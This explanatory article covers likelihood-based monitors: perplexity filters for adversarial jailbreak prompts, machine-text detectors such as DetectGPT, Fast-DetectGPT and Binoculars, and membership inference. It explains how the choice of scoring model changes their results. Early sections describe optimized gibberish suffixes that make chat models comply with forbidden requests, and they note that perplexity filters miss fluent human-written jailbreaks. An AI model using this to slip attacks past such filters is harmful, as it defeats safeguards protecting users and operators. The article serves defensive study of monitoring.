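# How the choice of scoring model affects likelihood-based monitoring of AI inputs and outputs

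## What does a likelihood-based monitor measure, and which models take part?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A chatbot writes by drawing a piece from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The same probabilities also measure how predictable an existing text is. A likelihood-based monitor runs a text through a language model, combines the probabilities of its pieces into one score and acts on that score, for instance by blocking a prompt or marking an essay as machine-written.

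The practice took shape with *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), a tool that colours each word of a text by how predictable it is to a language model. With the colours, 35 students improved from 54% to 72% accuracy at telling machine text from human text. Early filters for chatbot prompts followed in 2023, after researchers showed that strings of optimized gibberish could make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse.

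The scoring model, or scorer, is the model chosen to supply the probabilities. The score depends on both the text and the scorer, so a different scorer gives the same text a different score.

### From token probabilities to a score

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer splits it into units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be several. The model assigns each token a probability between 0 and 1, which software usually reports as its natural logarithm, called the log probability. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a model labels a lukewarm restaurant comment, giving "Neutral" a log probability of −0.0214, or about 98%, and "Positive" a log probability of −4.8219, or about 0.8%.

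A token's surprisal is its log probability without the minus sign, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Here is a short sentence scored token by token, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| train | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| was | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| late | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| again | 0.02 | 3.91 |
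| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, about six in a billion. That figure is useless for comparing texts, because every extra token shrinks it. Monitors therefore average. The surprisals add up to 18.93 nats, or 3.16 per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, here about 23. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens the definition is

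$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given all the tokens before it. Some monitors threshold the average surprisal and others the perplexity. For a given scorer the two rank texts identically. (Since the average runs over tokens, scorers with different tokenizers average over different units.)

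One odd word can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If "again" becomes "purple", with a probability of five in a million, the perplexity of the sentence rises from 23 to 93 with everything else unchanged. Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, and any other property has to be inferred from that. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Reversing the meaning less than doubles the score, but a typo that leaves the meaning intact multiplies it by almost eight.

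Any model that gives token probabilities can act as the scorer. Developers train a base model, such as GPT-2, only to predict text. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This further training changes the token probabilities, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version are different scorers.

### Three uses of the same number

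Prompt filters, machine-text detectors and membership tests all start from surprisal, but they look for different things in it.

| | Prompt filter | Machine-text detector | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags text that is | too improbable | too probable | more probable to one particular model than it should be |
| Which model scores? | the protected model or any other | usually a stand-in for the source model | the target model, often with a reference model |
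| Which model is in question? | none; the question is whether the prompt is an attack | the source model, which may have written the text | the target model, which may have trained on the text |
| Is the operator free to choose the scorer? | yes | yes | only the reference model |

The prompt filters of 2023 targeted an attack in which a search algorithm appends a string of tokens to a forbidden request and keeps swapping tokens until a chat model complies. The resulting suffix looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is very high. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts by attacking the chat model Vicuna and scored them with GPT-2, which had no part in the attack. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*,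 instead had each of five chat models score the prompts sent to it. Their filter stopped practically every attack string, whichever of the five did the scoring. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that serving a model already involves computing the perplexity, so a well-built filter that uses the protected model's own score might need no extra computation.

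All of these filters miss attacks in fluent language. In Alon and Kamfonas's test set, a classifier using perplexity and prompt length caught 96% of the machine-generated prompts but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

A machine-text detector looks for text with high likelihood, because text generators choose high-probability words more often than people do. Gehrmann and colleagues compared human writing with articles from GPT-2 and from the *Washington Post*'s automated reporter. People used words outside the scoring model's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the generators did when GPT-2 was the scorer, and 1.67 times as often when BERT was. A detector that thresholds such a statistic without training on labelled examples is called zero-shot, though most newer ones first correct the raw likelihood in some way. The model that wrote the text is the source model. A scorer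 is matched if it is the source model and mismatched otherwise.

Membership inference asks whether a given text was in the training data of a given model, the target model. The simplest test flags any text to which the target assigns a low surprisal, since training lowers the surprisal of the training data. The trouble is that some text is easy for every model. Suppose the target averages 0.9 nats per token on a standard software licence and 2.4 on an unpublished memoir. The licence looks like the better-remembered text. Now score both with a second model, the reference model, which has seen neither: it gives 1.0 and 3.1. The target's advantage is 0.1 nats on the licence and 0.7 on the memoir, so the memoir is the real suspect. (These numbers too are illustrative.)

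Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, used an image classifier to show that the uncorrected test can be badly misleading. The test was right for 60% of images overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should have been clearest, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right. The test could therefore identify images that had not been in the training data, but it was useless for showing that an image had been. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes most uncorrected tests the same way. Correcting the test thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 of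 them for each of their main attacks.

An operator who filters prompts or detects machine-generated text can freely change the scoring model. A membership test checks whether the target model was trained on a given text, so the operator can change only the reference model.

### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

To turn scores into decisions, the operator sets a threshold. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests without attack suffixes, so that no plain request would exceed the threshold. Alon and Kamfonas searched for the threshold that best separated attacks from ordinary prompts in their data, which was 997. That number is meaningful only for GPT-2, and even there it is rough, because "This film is goodd" would exceed it, assuming both papers used the same size of GPT-2. Alon and Kamfonas found that the ordinary prompts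 with very high perplexity were often very short, or contained code, mathematics or languages other than English.

A harmless text over the threshold is a false positive. When Jain and colleagues ran ordinary instructions through their filter, it flagged 6.3% on average, with 11% for Vicuna as the scoring model and under 3% for Falcon-Instruct. If 1,000 out of 100,000 prompts are attacks and the filter catches them all, the average rate still adds about 6,200 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven marks an attack.

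Moving the threshold to miss fewer positives also raises more false alarms, which makes it hard to compare two scorers at any one setting. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

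A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 can still be informative, because reversing its rule gives an AUROC above 0.5. Take five machine texts with average surprisals of 2.6, 3.0, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6 nats and five human texts with 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 and 3.2. A detector that treats low surprisal as the sign of a machine ranks a machine-human pair correctly when the machine text has the lower value. The machine text at 2.6 is lower than three of the human texts, those at 3.0 and 3.1 are each lower than one, and the other two are lower than none. The detector therefore ranks 5 of the 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.2, whereas a random score would get about half right. Treating *high* surprisal as the sign of a machine gives an AUROC of 0.8 on the same ten texts.

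The operator has to know beforehand that the signal is reversed, which requires labelled examples from the right source model. Otherwise, the detector's usual rule will mostly flag human-written text.

A score with an AUROC just under 0.5 barely separates the two classes. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) used various models to detect ChatGPT's writing. OPT-125M reached an AUROC of 0.81, while the much larger GPT-J-6B reached 0.45. Each test used 300 human and 300 machine texts, and with samples of that size an AUROC typically varies by about 0.02 by chance. The 0.45 may be a slight inversion, but GPT-J's score was still nearly useless for telling who wrote the text.

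AUROC can also mislead because it averages over every threshold, including those no operator would use, such as ones that wrongly flag half of all negatives. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of a model's training examples with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUROC is about 0.51, although it completely breaches the privacy of some people. The plain loss test has a higher AUROC, yet it identifies no training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend fixing a low false positive rate and reporting the share of positives caught at that rate. For example, the true positive rate at 5% false positives is the share of machine texts a detector catches when its threshold lets it flag at most 5% of human texts. This measure is more suitable than AUROC for a monitor that will be used to accuse students or block customers. The two measures can rank scorers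 differently, so anyone claiming that one scorer beats another should say which measure they used.

### Why the scorer is usually a stand-in

Outsiders can rarely use the model behind ChatGPT as a scorer, though it is the obvious choice for detecting ChatGPT's writing. A monitor needs the probability of a text that somebody else supplies, and commercial interfaces return log probabilities, if at all, only for the words the model has just generated. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page that covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, describes an option to return them for output tokens, with at most 20 alternatives per position. Some models don't support this option. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

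Other providers offer less access to log probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for log probabilities and always returns an empty field. Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 but has since withdrawn them from newer models. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that it was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

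A company that runs its own model can see every probability the model computes and can use that model to filter prompts. Outsiders lack this access, so they use models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2 or OPT, which give the full probability distribution over next tokens for any text.

Another difficulty in detection is that the operator often doesn't know which model wrote the text, or whether any did, and no interface could fix that. Mireshghallah and colleagues treat this as the normal case and call the scorer a surrogate. Even an operator who knows the source model and can run it usually lacks the prompt. The source model's probability for each word depended on the prompt, so the probabilities come out differently when the operator recomputes them from the text alone. Gehrmann and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. In their preliminary checks, the influence of a hidden opening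 seemed to fade quickly as the text went on, but they called for a proper study.

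## Why do two scoring models disagree about the same text?

Average surprisal depends on how varied the author's writing is and how far the scoring model's probabilities are from the author's. Changing the scoring model changes only the second factor, but that can be enough to reverse how human and machine texts rank by surprisal, so that a detector flags the human texts and passes the machine ones.

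### Entropy plus divergence

Treat the author of a text, human or machine, as a probability distribution $P$ over possible texts, and write $Q$ for the scorer's distribution. Over many texts from $P$, the average surprisal under $Q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The entropy, $H(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log P(x)]$, is the average surprisal the author's texts would have under a perfect model of that author. Someone who writes form letters has low entropy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log (P(x)/Q(x))]$, is the average extra surprisal from scoring with $Q$ instead. The identity follows from splitting $-\log Q(x)$ into $-\log P(x)$ plus $\log (P(x)/Q(x))$ and averaging over texts from $P$.

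The divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise, so a scorer's average surprisal is never lower than the author's entropy. The divergence from $P$ to $Q$ usually differs from the divergence from $Q$ to $P$, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

The identity applies to averages, but a monitor judges one text at a time. This difference matters less for long texts. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that the probability of a text's log perplexity being far from an average of this kind falls exponentially with length. The identity also assumes that the scorer was not trained on the texts. Training lowers their surprisal below the sum of entropy and divergence, and a membership test checks for that shortfall.

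How large are the two terms in real models? Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, scored 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They report results in bits per byte, which allows comparison across tokenizers. (A bit is 0.69 nats, and a byte is about one English character.) The lowest average surprisal of any model was about 0.71 bits per byte, which by the identity is a rough ceiling on the entropy of the passages. The median divergences between pairs of models were:

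| Pair of models | Median divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| The same model trained from two random seeds | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after compression to 8-bit weights | 0.44 |
| Two sizes of the same model | 0.48 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Two randomly chosen models therefore differ by about three times the entropy of the text. Kishino and colleagues estimate divergence from how much the difference between two models' log likelihoods varies across texts. The larger figures are rough because this shortcut, from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), assumes that both models fit the texts well. Still, the table suggests that scorers are not interchangeable, since even compressing one to save memory changes its likelihoods about as much as fine-tuning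 does.

### How a ranking reverses

Let $P_h$ be human writing and $P_m$ the source model. Applying the identity to each and subtracting gives the gap between their average surprisals:

$$\text{human} - \text{machine} = \big[H(P_h) - H(P_m)\big] + \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_h\,\|\,Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m\,\|\,Q)\big]$$

Choosing a different scorer changes only the divergences, because the entropies depend on who or what wrote the text. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' tests on ChatGPT's writing, for example, the writers' entropies were the same whether the scorer was OPT-125M or GPT-J-6B. A detector that treats low surprisal as a sign of machine text needs human text to have the higher average surprisal. The order reverses when the scorer's divergence from machine text exceeds its divergence from human text by more than the human writers' entropy exceeds the machine's.

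A reversal can occur even in a language with only three tokens, A, B and C. People write them with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the machine with (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and both choose each token independently. Scorer 1 is an exact copy of the machine. Scorer 2 has probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). All figures below are in nats per token.

| Scorer | Text | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
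| 1 | human | 1.055 | 0.311 | 1.366 |
| 1 | machine | 0.898 | 0 | 0.898 |
| 2 | human | 1.055 | 0.092 | 1.146 |
| 2 | machine | 0.898 | 0.566 | 1.464 |

(One row is off by 0.001 through rounding.)

Scorer 1 averages 1.37 nats per token on human text and 0.90 on machine text, so the usual rule of flagging low-scoring text as machine-written works. Scorer 2 averages 1.15 on human text and 1.46 on machine text, so the same rule flags human text instead. Over passages of 100 tokens, random variation between tokens nearly averages out, and the rule's AUROC is close to 1 with scorer 1 and close to 0 with scorer 2.

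A perfect model of human writing would fail here too. Its probabilities would be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so its average surprisal would be 1.05 nats on human text and 1.12 on machine text. A detector that treats low surprisal as a sign of machine text would therefore rank the two the wrong way round.

The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Falcon-7B to score text from different source models. With low surprisal as the sign of machine text, the AUROC was 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.03 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, each measured on about 250 pairs of human and machine texts. Nearly all of the smaller model's texts were less predictable to Falcon-7B than human writing. Five of the detectors in the comparison, all built on Falcon-7B, had AUROCs below 0.5 on the same five source models and above 0.5 on the other three. The AUROCs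 alone can't show whether the smaller model's text has higher entropy or diverges more from Falcon-7B.

Either term can cause problems by itself. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) uses the identity to explain why image models often assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar pictures than to the kind they were trained on. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, does this with handwritten digits. The digits are simpler images, so their entropy is probably lower, which can outweigh their greater divergence from the model. By the same reasoning, very repetitive text can get low surprisal from a scorer that models it badly.

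Prompting the source model differently also changes both terms. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity position by position to a pair of scorers, one as $P$ and the other as $Q$. It compares text that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct wrote from an instruction with text the same model wrote by continuing a passage. The sum of entropy and divergence was lower for the instructed text. Most of the drop came from the divergence on CNN/DailyMail and WikiText and from the entropy on SQuAD and ELI5, while both fell on XSum. So the size of each term depends on the task and genre as well as on the models.

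### The ideal test and its missing half

Suppose an operator knew both distributions exactly. The best score would then be the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_m(x)}{P_h(x)}$$

which is the text's probability under the source model divided by its probability under human writing. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, guarantees that no other test catches more machine texts at the same false positive rate. It follows that no other test has a higher AUROC, a point that *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies to language models.

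The logarithm of the ratio is the text's surprisal under human writing minus its surprisal under the source model. A single scoring model provides at most one of these two values. Even an exact copy of the source model does not measure how likely a person would be to write the same words.

Scorer 1, the exact copy of the machine, can rank passages wrongly because it has no way to account for how likely a person is to write them. The machine is 1.5 times as likely as a person to write an A, 1.5 times as likely to write a C, and a quarter as likely to write a B. The four-token passage CCCC is therefore about five times as probable from the machine as from a person ($1.5^4$), while AAAB is slightly more probable from a person ($1.5^3 \times 0.25 = 0.84$). But scorer 1 gives CCCC an average surprisal of 1.20 nats and AAAB only 0.96, so it ranks AAAB as more machine-like. This happens because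 C is an unusual token for the machine, even though it is more unusual still for a person.

Low surprisal suggests machine-written text if the scorer is a good copy of the source model, but human-written text if the scorer is a good model of human writing. Scorer 2 is much closer to the human distribution than to the machine's, so low surprisal under it suggests that a person wrote the text. Real scorers are harder to place because they learn mostly from human text but also resemble other language models.

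The human distribution is unknown, so the denominator has to be approximated. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, sort the approximations into two kinds. Some methods use an outside reference, such as a second language model. Others score many altered versions of the text and average the scores. Centred scores, which subtract the expected score from the observed score, are an example of the second kind.

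Koike and colleagues also prove that the same ratio is ideal for membership inference, under strong assumptions. They assume that the target model has unlimited capacity and perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so a text that occurs $k$ times among $N$ training texts gets probability $k/N$. Let $q$ be the text's probability under human writing. If nobody deliberately put the text in, $k$ follows a binomial distribution with $N$ draws and success probability $q$. If somebody put in one copy, $k$ is one plus a binomial with $N-1$ draws and the same success probability. Dividing the second probability of getting $k$ by the first gives $k/(Nq)$, which is the text's probability under the target model divided by its probability under human writing. This result supports the correction in the example of the software licence and the memoir, where the reference model stands in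 for human writing. Real language models usually train on their data only once, and Koike and colleagues acknowledge that other statistics may work better for them.

Detection gets harder as source models improve, even when the human distribution $P_h$ and the source model's distribution $P_m$ are both known. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) shows that, for independent tokens and a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine texts the ideal test misses shrinks roughly as $\exp(-n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_h\,\|\,P_m))$ for texts of $n$ tokens. In the three-token language this divergence is 0.31 nats, so once texts are long, each further token removes about 27% of the remaining misses. A source model that imitates people more closely has a smaller divergence, so the test needs longer texts to reach the same accuracy.

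### Can divergence from the source model rank the scorers?

If the source model is out of reach, an obvious plan is to score with whichever available model is closest to it. Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Mismatch Risk*, offer a theorem in support. Let $T$ be any detection score whose absolute value never exceeds $B$, and write $P_{\mathrm{src}}$ for the source model and $P_{\mathrm{sur}}$ for the scorer, or surrogate. Then

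$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{src}}}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{sur}}}[T]\big| \le B\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{src}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{sur}})}$$

The proof starts from the difference between the two expectations, which is the sum, over all texts, of $T(x)$ times the difference between the two probabilities of $x$. Since $|T(x)|$ is at most $B$, the difference in expectations is at most $B$ times the sum of the absolute differences in probability. That sum is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and multiplying by $2B$ gives the bound.

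The bound is correct, but it rules nothing out for nearly any text a monitor would meet. Two numbers between $-B$ and $B$ can't differ by more than $2B$, and the bound reaches $2B$ when the divergence reaches 2 nats. This is the divergence of the whole passage, which adds up token by token. At a modest 0.05 nats per token, it reaches 2 nats in 40 tokens and 10 nats in 200, where the bound allows a difference of about $4.5B$, more than twice what is possible. By Kishino and colleagues' measurements, two copies of one model trained from different random seeds would reach 2 nats in about 24 characters, and they are about 80 nats apart on passages of 972 bytes. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is sharper and always stays below $2B$, but at 10 nats it is below $2B$ by less than 0.01%.

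Another problem is that the theorem compares expectations of the same score $T$ over texts from two models, the source and the surrogate. When an operator changes scorers, $T$ changes and the texts still come from the source, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. It does support the narrower claim that, for very short texts or very close models, a scorer's average score on the source model's writing will be similar to its average score on its own writing.

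Sun and colleagues conclude that the best surrogate is the one with the smallest divergence from the source. Even where it is tight, the bound doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't include human writing. How well a detector separates human from machine text depends on its scores for both.

An imperfect copy of the source model can be a better detector than a perfect one. In the three-token language, a third scorer with probabilities (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) diverges from the source model by 0.05 nats per token, whereas scorer 1 is an exact copy. But the third scorer gives A and C the same surprisal, 0.80 nats, and B a surprisal of 2.30. For passages of a given length, its score depends only on the number of Bs, and so does the ideal likelihood ratio. It therefore ranks those passages exactly as the ideal test would, putting CCCC (0.80 nats per token) ahead of AAAB (1.17), which scorer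 1 ranks in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues found a similar case in their measurements: on text from GPT-OSS-20B, a corrected likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.68 with GPT-OSS-20B itself as the scorer and 0.88 with Qwen-3B, although matched scorers did best for the other eight source models they tested.

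## How do machine-text detectors correct a raw likelihood score?

A detector that flags low surprisal misses machine text written in response to an unusual prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 writing a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The open-weight model Falcon gave the reply an average surprisal of 2.20 nats per token, well above the mean for both human and machine text, so raw likelihood points to a human author. The prompt made "capybara" a likely word for GPT-4, but the detector scores the reply without the prompt. Such a detector can also flag human text, because the continuation of a prompt like "1, 2, 3," has very low surprisal whoever writes it.

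Most newer zero-shot detectors therefore compare the text's likelihood with a baseline that varies with the text's difficulty. In three of the four detectors below, the baseline uses a second model, which the operator also has to choose.

| Detector | Models to choose | Baseline for the text's likelihood | Sign of machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | scoring model and mask-filling model | reworded copies of the text | high score |
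| Fast-DetectGPT | scoring model and sampling model | other tokens at the same positions | high score |
| Binoculars | performer and observer | other tokens at the same positions | low score |
| Context Perturbation Discrepancy | one scoring model | the same tokens with almost no context | high score |

### DetectGPT rewords the text

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, start from the hypothesis that rewording a model's own text usually lowers its likelihood under that model, whereas rewording human text may raise or lower it. Their score is

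$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x)\big]$$

where $p$ is the scoring model and $q$ produces reworded copies $\tilde x$ of the text $x$. The copies come from a mask-filling model, which is a language model trained to fill in blanks. The procedure blanks out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone and has the mask-filling model T5-3B fill the gaps. It does this 100 times, scores every copy, and subtracts the copies' average log probability from the original's. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores adds about 0.02 to the AUROC.

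Mitchell and colleagues interpret the score as a curvature. Picture texts as points in a space of meanings, with $f$ as the log probability at each point and the copies as small random steps $z$ away from $x$. Then

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z\,f(x+z) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_f(x)$$

where the trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{tr}\,H_f$, is the sum of $f$'s second derivatives. A large score means that the text sits near a local peak of the scorer's probability. This is an analogy more than a derivation, since real text is discrete, but it explains why the copies have to be sensible. Random tokens would lower the likelihood of almost any text, whoever wrote it.

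The mask-filling model therefore affects the result even though it does no scoring. Detection was better with larger versions of T5 and poor when the blanks were filled with random vocabulary. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that weak rewordings explain their lower accuracy on medical answers. With a good mask-filling model, the gain over plain likelihood can be large. On news articles both generated and scored by GPT-NeoX, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.95.

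The drawback is cost, because every copy needs its own pass through the scoring model.

### Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with its alternatives

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, leave the text as it is and look at the other tokens that could have stood at each position. A sampling model $q$ says how likely each alternative is, and the scoring model $p$ supplies the log probabilities. At position $j$ of the text, the mean and variance of those log probabilities are

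$$\mu_j = \sum_{v} q(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j}), \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \sum_{v} q(v\mid x_{<j})\log^2 p(v\mid x_{<j}) - \mu_j^2$$

with the sums running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score for the text is

$$d(x) = \frac{\sum_j \big[\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j}) - \mu_j\big]}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

Subtracting $\mu_j$ centres the score. A positive score means that the scoring model assigns higher probability to the text's tokens than it does, on average, to the sampling model's alternatives. When one model does both the scoring and the sampling, $-\mu_j$ is the entropy of that model's prediction, so the numerator is the log likelihood plus the summed entropy.

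One pass through each model gives all the probabilities these sums need. On one set of news texts, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes.

Centring also improved accuracy, raising the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.99 when five source models each scored their own text. It helped most where plain likelihood was barely better than chance. On Wikipedia-style passages written and scored by Llama-13B, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.87.

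The choice of sampling model also affects detection. When GPT-J scored its own Wikipedia-style passages, the AUROC was 0.99 with GPT-J as the sampling model and 0.88 with GPT-2. A model other than the source sometimes works slightly better. Across three source models, the average AUROC was 0.9945 with GPT-J as the sampling model and 0.9925 when each source model did its own sampling.

Centring needs the whole distribution, including the unlikely tokens that commercial interfaces leave out. *Glimpse* (2024), which presents a method for estimating the missing part, gives an example in which the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. Suppose an interface returned only these three. If ten tokens shared the remaining 0.28 equally, the expected surprisal would be 1.95 nats, but if ten thousand shared it, the expected surprisal would be 3.89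 nats. An error of that size could easily exceed the difference between human and machine text, so the detector's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### Binoculars divides instead of subtracting

Hans and colleagues use two models that they call the observer and the performer. In their default setup the observer is Falcon-7B, a base model, and the performer is Falcon-7B-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. The Binoculars score of a text of $L$ tokens is

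$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_{\mathrm{perf}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\sum_v p_{\mathrm{obs}}(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log p_{\mathrm{perf}}(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the text's average surprisal under the performer. The denominator is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, and it gives the average surprisal the performer would assign to tokens drawn from the observer. (The two models must share a vocabulary. The general formula in the paper puts the observer in the numerator, but the paper states that its experiments used Falcon-7B-Instruct there.)

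The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classed it as machine-written. Dividing the text's surprisal of 2.20 nats per token by 0.73 gives an expected surprisal of about 3.0. The text was hard to predict, but easier than expected for such an odd subject.

If the observer in Binoculars is also used as the sampling model in Fast-DetectGPT, and the performer as the scoring model, both methods start from the same actual and expected surprisal. Fast-DetectGPT divides the difference between them by the standard deviation, while Binoculars takes their ratio. The example below shows the calculation for one position, with invented probabilities and a vocabulary of three tokens.

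| Token | Base model (observer, sampling) | Tuned model (performer, scoring) | Surprisal under tuned model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 | +0.95 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | −1.47 | 2.05 |

The expected surprisal is 0.50 × 0.36 + 0.30 × 1.61 + 0.20 × 2.30 = 1.12 nats, and the standard deviation is 0.80. If the text has token A here, Fast-DetectGPT gives (1.12 − 0.36) / 0.80 = 0.95 and Binoculars gives 0.36 / 1.12 = 0.32. Under both methods, A suggests machine text, while B and C suggest human text.

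Tang and colleagues ran both detectors with the Falcon pair in these roles on three benchmarks of human and machine text (GEN, DetectRL-X and HART). Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.46, 0.68 and 0.91, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.47, 0.69 and 0.91, so the choice between ratio and difference evidently mattered little.

Hans and colleagues support the correction with results at very strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, perplexity under Falcon detected 65% of ChatGPT's news articles and Binoculars detected 95%. On student essays the figures were 78% and 98%. (The news set has 2,500 human texts, so 0.01% is less than one text, and the figures there describe a threshold with no false positives.) AUROC would show little of this difference, since plain perplexity already reached 0.99 or higher on both sets.

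### What centring removes and what it leaves

Centring removes the part of the surprisal that comes from the scorer's uncertainty at each position. Suppose a machine text consists entirely of positions like the one in the table, and the machine chooses tokens with the base model's probabilities. Its average surprisal is 1.12 nats. Suppose a human text consists of more predictable positions, where the base model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the tuned model gives them 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the person chooses them with probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The human text averages 0.59 nats, so a detector using plain likelihood would mistake it for the machine text. But its expected surprisal is only 0.41 nats, so it is 0.18 nats per token more surprising than expected, while the machine text is exactly as surprising as expected. Centring therefore correctly gives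 the human text the higher score, as does the Binoculars ratio (1.44 for the human text and 1.00 for the machine text).

Centring works only because the scorer's prediction varies from position to position. If the prediction were the same everywhere, as in the language of independent tokens used earlier, centring would shift every text's average log likelihood by the same amount and leave the ranking of texts unchanged.

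Mismatch with the source model remains. Write $r$ for the author's probabilities at some position and let one model $p$ fill both roles. The average centred log probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim r}[\log p(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[\log p(v)] = H(p) - \big[H(r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)\big]$$

The bracket is the sum of entropy and divergence at a single position. If $r$ equals $p$, all the terms cancel, no matter how many tokens could plausibly come next. Otherwise, the score still includes the divergence and any difference between the author's entropy and the scorer's. Text from a source model that differs greatly from the scorer can therefore still look more surprising than expected, as human text does.

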